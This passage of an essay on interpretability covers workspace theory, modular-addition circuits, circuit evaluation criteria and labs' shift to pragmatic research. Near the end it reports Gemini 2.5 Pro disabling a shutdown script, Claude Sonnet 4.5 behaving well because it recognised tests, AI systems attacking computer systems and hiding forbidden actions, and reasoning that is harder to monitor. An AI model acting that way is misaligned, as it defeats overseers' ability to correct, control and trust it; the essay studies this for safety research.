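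The two sides also disagree about what current behaviour shows. Carlsmith argues that anyone who treats strange or harmful behaviour as evidence of alien motives should treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence against such motives. In 2025 Carlsmith had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal. A reader of the essay replied that, on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, good behaviour from systems that cannot escape control is unsurprising whatever their motives, so it is weak evidence of what those motives are.

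Carlsmith argues convincingly that strange concepts alone do not imply catastrophe. But Carlsmith also finds it plausible that current models have quite alien motives, and calls relying on such motives in superintelligent systems extremely dangerous. We cannot tell from feature labels how alien the motives are, because the labels come mostly from ordinary text, where honesty and a similar concept, "schmonesty", would apply to the same cases. Ronge and colleagues found a small example of this problem in a feature that seemed to represent "coffee" until someone tried "coffin".

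Carlsmith recommends judging how humanlike a system is by its overall behaviour, because human behaviour also comes from a messy mix of heuristics. By that standard, Haiku's unusual way of adding 36 and 59 does not make its concept of a sum alien. The mechanism still matters for prediction, because it determines what the model will do in untested cases.

### The comparison with the human workspace

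The J-lens experiments also invite a different comparison, between the role of concepts in a model and their role in a human mind. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists Anthropic invited to comment, helped develop global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel and without awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processes, so that a person can report it, remember it briefly and reason with it. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it broadcast in this way.

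Dehaene and Naccache find several parallels in Claude. The J-lens picks out concepts that the model can report, as researchers do with people by asking what they saw. Many later computations can use the same concept, and only a small part of the model's activity is available in this way. Replacing the concept "Spanish" with "French" affected Claude's answers about the language but not its ability to continue writing in Spanish, which resembles the human division between deliberate and automatic processing. Dehaene and Naccache call the findings a landmark, though they have more reason than most to welcome support for their own theory.

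They also describe major differences:

- **Recurrence.** Loops between brain areas keep a thought active. A transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Its successive layers, and the text that it writes and then reads, may partly make up for this.
- **Body.** Claude has no body with a location in space or signals of pleasure and pain.
- **Lasting memory.** A conversation does not change the model's weights, so Claude keeps no memory of its own past as people do. Within a conversation, however, all the earlier text is equally available to it.
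- **Capacity.** People can hold about three or four items in working memory, compared with about 25 active J-lens vectors. Many of those vectors overlap in meaning, and the later estimate of about six ideas is closer to the human figure.

In people, a stimulus that reaches awareness causes a sudden, widespread rise in brain activity after about a quarter of a second, while the response to a weaker stimulus fades. Dehaene and Naccache propose testing for this "ignition" in a model by showing it images of gradually increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, early layers should respond gradually and the J-space should switch on abruptly. Anthropic has since found that when evidence is ambiguous, early layers represent the ambiguity and the J-space quickly settles on one interpretation. Asking a model to hold a concept in mind also made it moderately worse at arithmetic, as we would expect if the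 two tasks compete for a limited workspace.

Other proposed tests come from research on human awareness. In one, the repeated As in a sequence such as AAAAB create an expectation of another A, but the overall pattern ends in B. People can learn the repetition without awareness, but not the overall pattern. Another test requires a person to connect two events across a delay. The version for Claude used a list that ended with "river" whenever it began with "violin", with other words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired Claude's ability to predict "river" across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

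The most informative result so far comes from a test of whether Claude could avoid naming a concept. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the "France" vector in early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. In people, the prefrontal cortex similarly helps suppress automatic responses. The ablation result is evidence about the concept's function that a list of the texts that activate "France" could not have provided.

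Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious in the same collection. They agree that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. But these representations may not form a single stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model. Some might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little interaction between them. The J-lens selects directions that affect future words, so their wide influence does not show that they belong to one system.

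If Claude has a workspace, the J-lens probably gives a distorted view of it. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" have separate vectors, although the model may use one concept for all three. "Sheepdog" may have no vector. Butlin and colleagues would find the case for a unified stream stronger if researchers found attention heads that accurately copy most of the privileged representations. The existing evidence is based on averages and could come from heads that copy only some of these representations. The original workspace theory also requires specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast, and Gurnee and colleagues did not find clear modules in Claude.

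Butlin and colleagues separate conscious access, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from subjective experience. They consider the results evidence for access but remain highly uncertain about experience, which might require living cells, a body or something else that human studies take for granted. They point out that merely thinking that something is bad does not feel bad. A readable concept of distress in a model could therefore resemble a person's thought about distress more than the distress itself.

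The workspace comparison is about the system that makes concepts available, not about what those concepts include. A model could have a workspace very like a person's and still reason with "schmonesty", a concept that resembles honesty but has different boundaries.

### Evidence that would justify "humanlike"

Matching errors are more informative than matching successes, because there are many ways to get the right answer. Suppose a person and a model each classify 90% of remarks correctly as sincere or sarcastic. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same verdict on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the remarks. The agreement beyond chance is

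$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

so if they agree on 91% of remarks, $\kappa$ is 0.5. To show that a feature shares the human concept's weaknesses, researchers would look for the same pattern in the feature's own mistakes, such as missing deadpan remarks that people also miss.

For unfamiliar cases, researchers should choose examples that fit one concept but not a similar one. A test of honesty could include true statements that mislead, sincere mistakes, lines spoken by an actor and reports that omit an important fact. It should also include situations that rarely occur in text, such as one software agent deceiving another. People will disagree about some of these cases, so researchers should compare the feature's match with people to how often people agree with each other. If two people typically agree on 80% of the cases, a feature that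 matches a typical person's answers on 80% applies the concept to new cases about as another person would. Researchers would have to set the feature's threshold before seeing the answers so that they couldn't adjust it to fit them.

Testing whether a feature has the same causal role as a human concept requires experiments on both people and models. Researchers could tell people that a false statement in a story was either a lie or a mistake, and measure how this changes their trust in the speaker, the blame they assign and their expectations about the speaker's next statement. In a model, they would leave the story unchanged and set the deception feature first to its normal value for mistakes, then to its normal value for lies. If the feature works as the human concept does, the same judgements should change in similar proportions, while the model's estimate of whether the statement is true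 should stay the same.

A comparison of inner conflict in models and people could start with the "BUT" signal in Sonnet 4.5, although the model usually still argued for the option it had rejected. A person with a real objection might hesitate or qualify the argument, but might also argue for the rejected option as Claude did, as people do in assigned debates. Researchers would need to give people the same task, then test whether changing the signal's strength makes the model hesitate where people do.

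## What a full account of a large model would have to contain

Testing one concept, such as honesty or inner conflict, leaves nearly all of a model unexplained. Many researchers have hoped for a nearly complete account of what a model computes, one that is faithful to the model and predicts how it will behave on new inputs. Nobody has such an account of a large language model, but researchers have something close to one for a very small transformer, and it shows what an account of a large model would need.

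### A network explained almost completely

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Beckmann and Queloz use this task to illustrate principled understanding. The network has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and about 226,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

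The network places each number on several dials. On the dial with frequency $k$, each step of 1 moves the hand by $k/113$ of a full turn, so the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each angle. The attention and MLP layers then add the angles of the two numbers, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, using the identity

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

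and a similar one for the sine. Finally, the output matrices give each possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each dial. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

On the dial with frequency 14, for example, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1 degrees. These angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is the position of 37. One dial is not enough, because 45 is only 3.2 degrees from 37 on this dial and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five dials, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have a weight of 1, the correct answer scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4.

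Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by substituting it for parts of the network. Replacing the final scores with the five-dial formula reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. According to the explanation, the MLP sends everything useful to the output along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each dial. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Removing any one of the five dials' frequencies also made the network worse, but removing any other frequency did no harm.

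The explanation is still incomplete. A simple formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but it fits the other 79 less well. The improvement in the loss also suggests that something is missing, because an exact description of the network would reproduce its small errors.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work by Zhong and colleagues, who called the method above the "clock" algorithm and found that some networks learn a different one, the "pizza" algorithm. A network can also run several algorithms in parallel. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a dial. For 100 and 50 on the dial with frequency 14, the midpoint lies in the direction of 105.1 degrees, and doubling that angle gives the same 210.3 degrees as before. If the two numbers are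 on nearly opposite sides of the dial, however, the midpoint is close to the centre and the dial provides almost no signal. The sums that should be hard for the pizza algorithm therefore differ from those that should be hard for the clock algorithm, even though both compute the same answer.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) filled in a missing step in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* by explaining how the MLP works in networks that use the pizza algorithm. Each neuron contributes roughly one thin rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that researchers could not yet explain how training produces these algorithms as clearly as how the algorithms work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the apparently different solutions as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

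### What a larger account would need

A full account has to identify the right parts, which in the addition network are the ten directions. A dictionary with one feature for each sum, such as "the answer is 37", could have accurate labels and still not show the dials, just as separate features for Monday and Tuesday don't show the circle of weekdays.

A full account also has to describe how the parts interact. Someone could know that the network represents angles, and that removing them stops it from adding, without knowing that it adds the angles together. The trigonometric identity describes that step. For language models, attribution graphs show some of the steps on individual prompts, but their error terms and frozen attention patterns leave others unexplained.

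The account should follow from the weights as well as the activations. In the addition network, Nanda and colleagues showed that the matrix connecting the neurons to the output consists almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size. This was a useful confirmation, because the researchers could also check every possible input. Nobody can check every input to a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens. A pattern in the activations may hold only for the texts researchers have tried, whereas the weights are the same for every text.

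Coverage is much harder to achieve for a language model. The addition network only adds, so explaining how it adds explains its ordinary behaviour. A language model translates, writes code, tells jokes and refuses requests, so an account of how it recalls state capitals covers very little of its behaviour.

Finally, an account should predict behaviour that researchers have not yet seen. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to track the addition network's training before its accuracy on new sums suddenly jumped. They measured its loss with only the five key frequencies present, and its loss on the training data with those frequencies removed. These measures showed that the network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes through them, built the general algorithm over the next 8,000, and then discarded what it had memorised. The jump came only in this last phase. But the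 researchers needed frequencies from the finished network to make these measurements, and they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by three criteria from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about John and Mary. Let $M$ be all the model's components, $C$ the components in the proposed circuit, and $F(S)$ the performance on the task when only the components in $S$ are working. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with the components in $K$ removed.

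- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone performs like the whole model, so $F(C) \approx F(M)$.
- **Completeness:** removing any part of the circuit has the same effect on the circuit as on the model, so $F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$ for every $K$ inside $C$.
- **Minimality:** every component in the circuit matters, at least after some set of other components has been removed.

Suppose a model recognises sarcasm if either component A or component B is working. A circuit containing only A is faithful, because it does the task as well as the model does. It isn't complete, because removing A stops the circuit but not the model, which still has B. A circuit containing both A and B is faithful and complete, and it is also minimal, because each component matters once the other is removed. Adding a component D that has nothing to do with sarcasm would make the circuit no longer minimal.

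The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 has 26 attention heads and recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Their completeness tests revealed gaps, which is unsurprising in a model with backup heads. Researchers can rarely check completeness thoroughly, since 26 heads have 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets.

These criteria test whether a circuit contains the right components, but not whether anyone understands what the components do. A list of 26 heads could pass all three with no description of what any head does. The explanation of the addition network is fuller because researchers could replace the network's components with formulas and it still worked.

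### Loss recovered

When researchers do have a description of a component, they often score it by loss recovered. They replace the component with something that follows the description, then compare the model's loss with its loss when the component is ablated:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

A score of 0% means the description does no better than ablation, and 100% means it does as well as the original component. Researchers can apply the same formula to a description of a whole model. If the model's loss is 2.0, ablation raises it to 12, and the description gives a loss of 2.5, the score is 9.5/10, or 95%.

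An explanation that scores 95% might still have missed everything that makes the model better than a much weaker one, because a language model with a loss of 2.5 would also score 95%. Bushnaq points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is a lot worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although they count equally on a linear scale. Bushnaq therefore measured the damage done by sparse autoencoders in training compute.

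*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a GPT-4-era online dialogue between researchers, includes a long argument about what score an explanation needs to be good enough. One participant roughly estimated that an explanation scoring below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, even if the baseline for the score is simple word frequencies instead of ablation. On that estimate, an explanation of 90% of GPT-4's performance might cover only abilities that are no cause for concern. Another participant replied that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at everything, so researchers could study those cases directly.

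The best results at the time were far below 98%. One attention head in GPT-2 Small makes the model less likely to repeat earlier words. A description of this "copy suppression" accounted for 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific description accounted for 30–40%. For the heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, participants guessed that a program following the textbook description exactly would recover 10–20%. They also disagreed about the neuron that detects French. Several neurons in the same model respond to French, so each probably does something narrower. Much of a neuron's value to the model may come from the ways its activations differ from what its label predicts.

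A low score can also result from a flawed test. Ablating a head changes the size of the residual stream, which affects later layers, and may remove something that another head normally cancels. Retraining the rest of the model around the explanation would help show whether the explanation or the test is at fault. One participant suggested a stricter standard, which an explanation that only sounded right would be very unlikely to meet. Researchers would add an explanation derived from a large model to a small one, then check whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large model's performance on a task where the two differ greatly.

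### Why a list is not enough

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries. If every pair could interact, the number of pairs would be

$$\frac{34{,}000{,}000 \times 33{,}999{,}999}{2} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{14}$$

Examining every pair of features in the dictionary, at one pair per second, would take about 18 million years. Even that would not give a full account of the model, because the dictionary covers a single layer and a feature can depend on a combination of several others.

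Most pairs of features never matter, and a token with 300 active features has only about 45,000 active pairs. But a different set of features is active on the next token, so an account of the whole model cannot just add up what happens on each token. Even if researchers sorted the 34 million features into groups of 1,000 similar ones, they would have 34,000 groups and about 578 million pairs of groups.

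The account of the addition network is short because it replaces a list with a rule. A table of all the answers has 12,769 entries, while the formula has five frequencies and five weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features such as "6 plus 9" for the final digits of a sum. An account of the model could replace a hundred such features with the statement that this part of the model adds final digits and drops the carry, as long as it also listed the exceptions.

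How far a large model allows this kind of compression is an empirical question. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) suspect that a network has some clear structure, which explains the main reasons for its behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also affect its performance. They think that published successes come from the clear structure and that there has been little progress on the heuristics. If they are right, the shortest accurate account of a language model might still be far too long for a person to read, and people would need software to consult a full account. Even very small networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, published online in January 2026, is a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

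### When several explanations fit

More than one account of a model may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found that several algorithms could match the same network and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

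A network with two hidden neurons shows how this can happen. It has to output 1 if exactly one of its inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1, and 0 otherwise:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

On one interpretation, $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on, and the network subtracts 2 if both are. On another, $h_1$ indicates whether at least one input is on, $h_2$ indicates whether both are, and the network answers yes if only the first is true. A researcher could try to decide between them by copying either neuron's value from one run of the network to another. This can produce six combinations of values, and if any output above ½ counts as yes, both interpretations predict the network's answer correctly for all six.

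These two interpretations are compatible, since one is a coarser version of the other. The clock and pizza algorithms are a more serious case because they are different processes that give the same answers. A researcher who picked the wrong one would wrongly predict which sums are difficult for the network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a deeper problem with causal abstraction, a formal version of the swapping experiments. Researchers propose an algorithm, such as "find the state, then find its capital", and a map from each of its variables to part of the network's activations. They then swap the value of a variable between two inputs. If the network always gives the answer the algorithm predicts, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

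Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm is an abstraction of every network. If no two inputs produce the same activation, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activation, run the proposed algorithm itself, and write back an activation that leads to the required output. The map is then running the algorithm instead of the network, much as a powerful probe can compute an answer that the model never represented. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights and got perfect scores on the task about John and Mary, which those models cannot do.

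The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, as most published experiments already do. The swaps of Texas for California and "spider" for "ant" move activations along fixed directions, so the proof doesn't undermine them. But allowing only linear maps assumes that models store information linearly, which is part of what researchers wanted to find out. Allowing nonlinear maps for concepts that seem to lie on curves makes the tests easier to pass for the wrong reasons. Testing the map on inputs unlike those used to build it would help, since a map that has only memorised the right substitutions should fail there.

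Méloux and colleagues point to a proposal that an explanation should meet several complementary criteria. The networks they studied were also tiny and performed only one function. A component of a language model takes part in thousands of tasks, so an interpretation that fits one of them by accident should usually fail on others. This expectation is reasonable but can't be confirmed, because nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a large model. In practice, researchers could treat two accounts as equally good when they give the same predictions about new inputs and interventions, and look for an experiment to decide between them when they don't.

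### A processor with a known design

One way to check the methods is to apply them to something people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording did this with a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor used in an early Atari games console. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, and engineers know what all of them do. The researchers treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment without noise, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

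The researchers removed the processor's transistors one at a time. Somewhat under half made no difference, a similar number stopped all three games, and some stopped only one. A transistor in the last group performs a small general operation, such as part of adding two binary digits, that only one of the games happened to need in that test. A researcher who didn't know the design might conclude that the processor contains *Donkey Kong* transistors. The activity of some transistors also followed the brightness of the screen, although they had no direct role in controlling it. Other standard analyses found real patterns, including the processor's clock signal, but did not reveal how the processor handles information.

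The warning applies most directly to ablation. If removing a feature makes a model worse at recognising sarcasm but not at the other tasks researchers tested, the feature may still do something more general that those other tasks don't require. The warning applies less to experiments that change the content of a computation. With a mistaken label, researchers would have been unlikely to predict the exact year that Haiku gave for a citation when they replaced its "6 plus 9" feature. The comparison with a processor is also limited because the games are programs stored outside the processor, whereas a language model learns its abilities and its basic operations together in the same weights.

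Engineers have a full account of the MOS 6502 that covers transistors, the logic gates they form, adders and registers, the instruction set, and the program for each game. A player who wants to know why Donkey Kong throws barrels needs the description of the game's program, while an engineer looking for a fault that corrupts every sum needs the descriptions of the transistors and logic gates. The account is complete because engineers can also explain how each level produces the one above it.

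### The laboratories change course

Interpretability researchers originally aimed to explain everything inside a model. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic programmes to open the black box and "understand all its pieces". Two of the field's leading teams have since moved away from that aim.

When Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, for several reasons. Features may spread across layers as well as overlap within them. Backup components make ablations hard to interpret. Models increasingly work by writing long chains of reasoning, calling tools and taking many turns, so the computation to explain is no longer a single pass through the network. They also saw no sign that building models to be interpretable from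 the start would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

The team was also disappointed with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. Larger dictionaries captured concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, which suggests that the error contains real content and not just noise. The team had judged its progress by how much this error fell, but came to think that this measure meant little. Eliminating the error would be excellent but unrealistic, and nobody could say what partly reducing it would allow researchers to do.

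The team now starts from a practical goal, picks a "proxy task" (a test on current models that measures progress towards the goal), and tries simple methods before complicated ones. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers then steered the model away from recognising tests, using a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than this simple direction.

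In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it, because it could not both finish its task and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need information about its activations to explain the behavior.

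These cases are good evidence that partial understanding can solve real problems, but weaker evidence about whether full understanding is possible. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out full understanding. They want ambitious reverse engineering to continue as one approach among several and to be judged by its results on the same tasks as the others. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports Nanda's blunter view that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

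Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction.

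The change is partly a response to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also expects a model's written reasoning to become a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The DeepMind team's investigation of the shutdown script depended on informative written reasoning. If models' written reasoning reveals less, investigators will need to examine activations more often, even for questions that were once easy to answer.

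### The case for continuing

Critics of the change argue that researchers are confusing what they can measure with what they need to know. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that demanding results within ten years steers people away from important science, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that reducing risk does not require a complete theory of intelligence. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

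*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more specific criticism that methods that examine a model's internals require more resources than methods that only use its outputs, yet both face the same tests. The research that does best on those tests will survive, but it may not be the research that produces understanding. This is a real danger, though Nanda, Engels and colleagues also allow for tests of understanding itself. In one, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to discover it. Another is whether researchers can correctly predict the effect of an intervention. A good explanation would do well on these tests even if a simpler method was better at changing the model's behaviour.

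Some researchers still think full understanding is attainable. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to the DeepMind post within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that knowing the mechanism helps most when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour, such as when the model might be scheming. As a sign of progress, Gao cited small language models trained with most of their weights set to zero, in which researchers can find simple circuits and test them rigorously.

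Cammarata is more optimistic still, because most neurons in current models seem to have one main job. As the next step, Cammarata proposes "rapid normal science", in which large numbers of AI agents would label neurons, trace circuits and run experiments to test the explanations. Cammarata describes the retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that "I feel I mostly understand", and reports similar results for the neurons of language models with up to trillions of parameters. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work.

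If Cammarata is right, researchers have a much better list of parts than they thought, but they still lack the rest of the account. Labels for every neuron in a trillion-parameter model would not explain how attention determines which information to move, or what happens when hundreds of neurons write to the residual stream at once. AI agents could do much of the kind of work that made the addition network so slow to explain, but the account would still need to be compressed enough for someone to use.

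### Matching the account to the question

How much of a model an account must cover depends on what someone wants to know. To explain why Gemini disabled the shutdown script, one sentence about conflicting instructions was enough, supported by the evidence that changing the instructions changed the behaviour. To explain why Haiku answers "Austin", researchers need the features for Texas and for capitals and the connections between them, but not the features for grammar or for French. A developer who wants to know whether a model will stay honest after further training needs an account of how training changes the model. In the addition network, the changes during training also took the longest to explain.

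Claims that a model lacks something require the most complete account of its internals. One hope for features was that researchers could list everything a model represents and confirm that nothing on the list was dangerous. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, even a participant who was generally optimistic about the field doubted this plan and thought it would require explaining something like 99.9% of a model's performance. Researchers can show that a model has a circuit for deception while knowing little about the rest of the model, but to show that it has no such circuit, they would have to account for the whole model, including the activity that current tools leave in their error terms.
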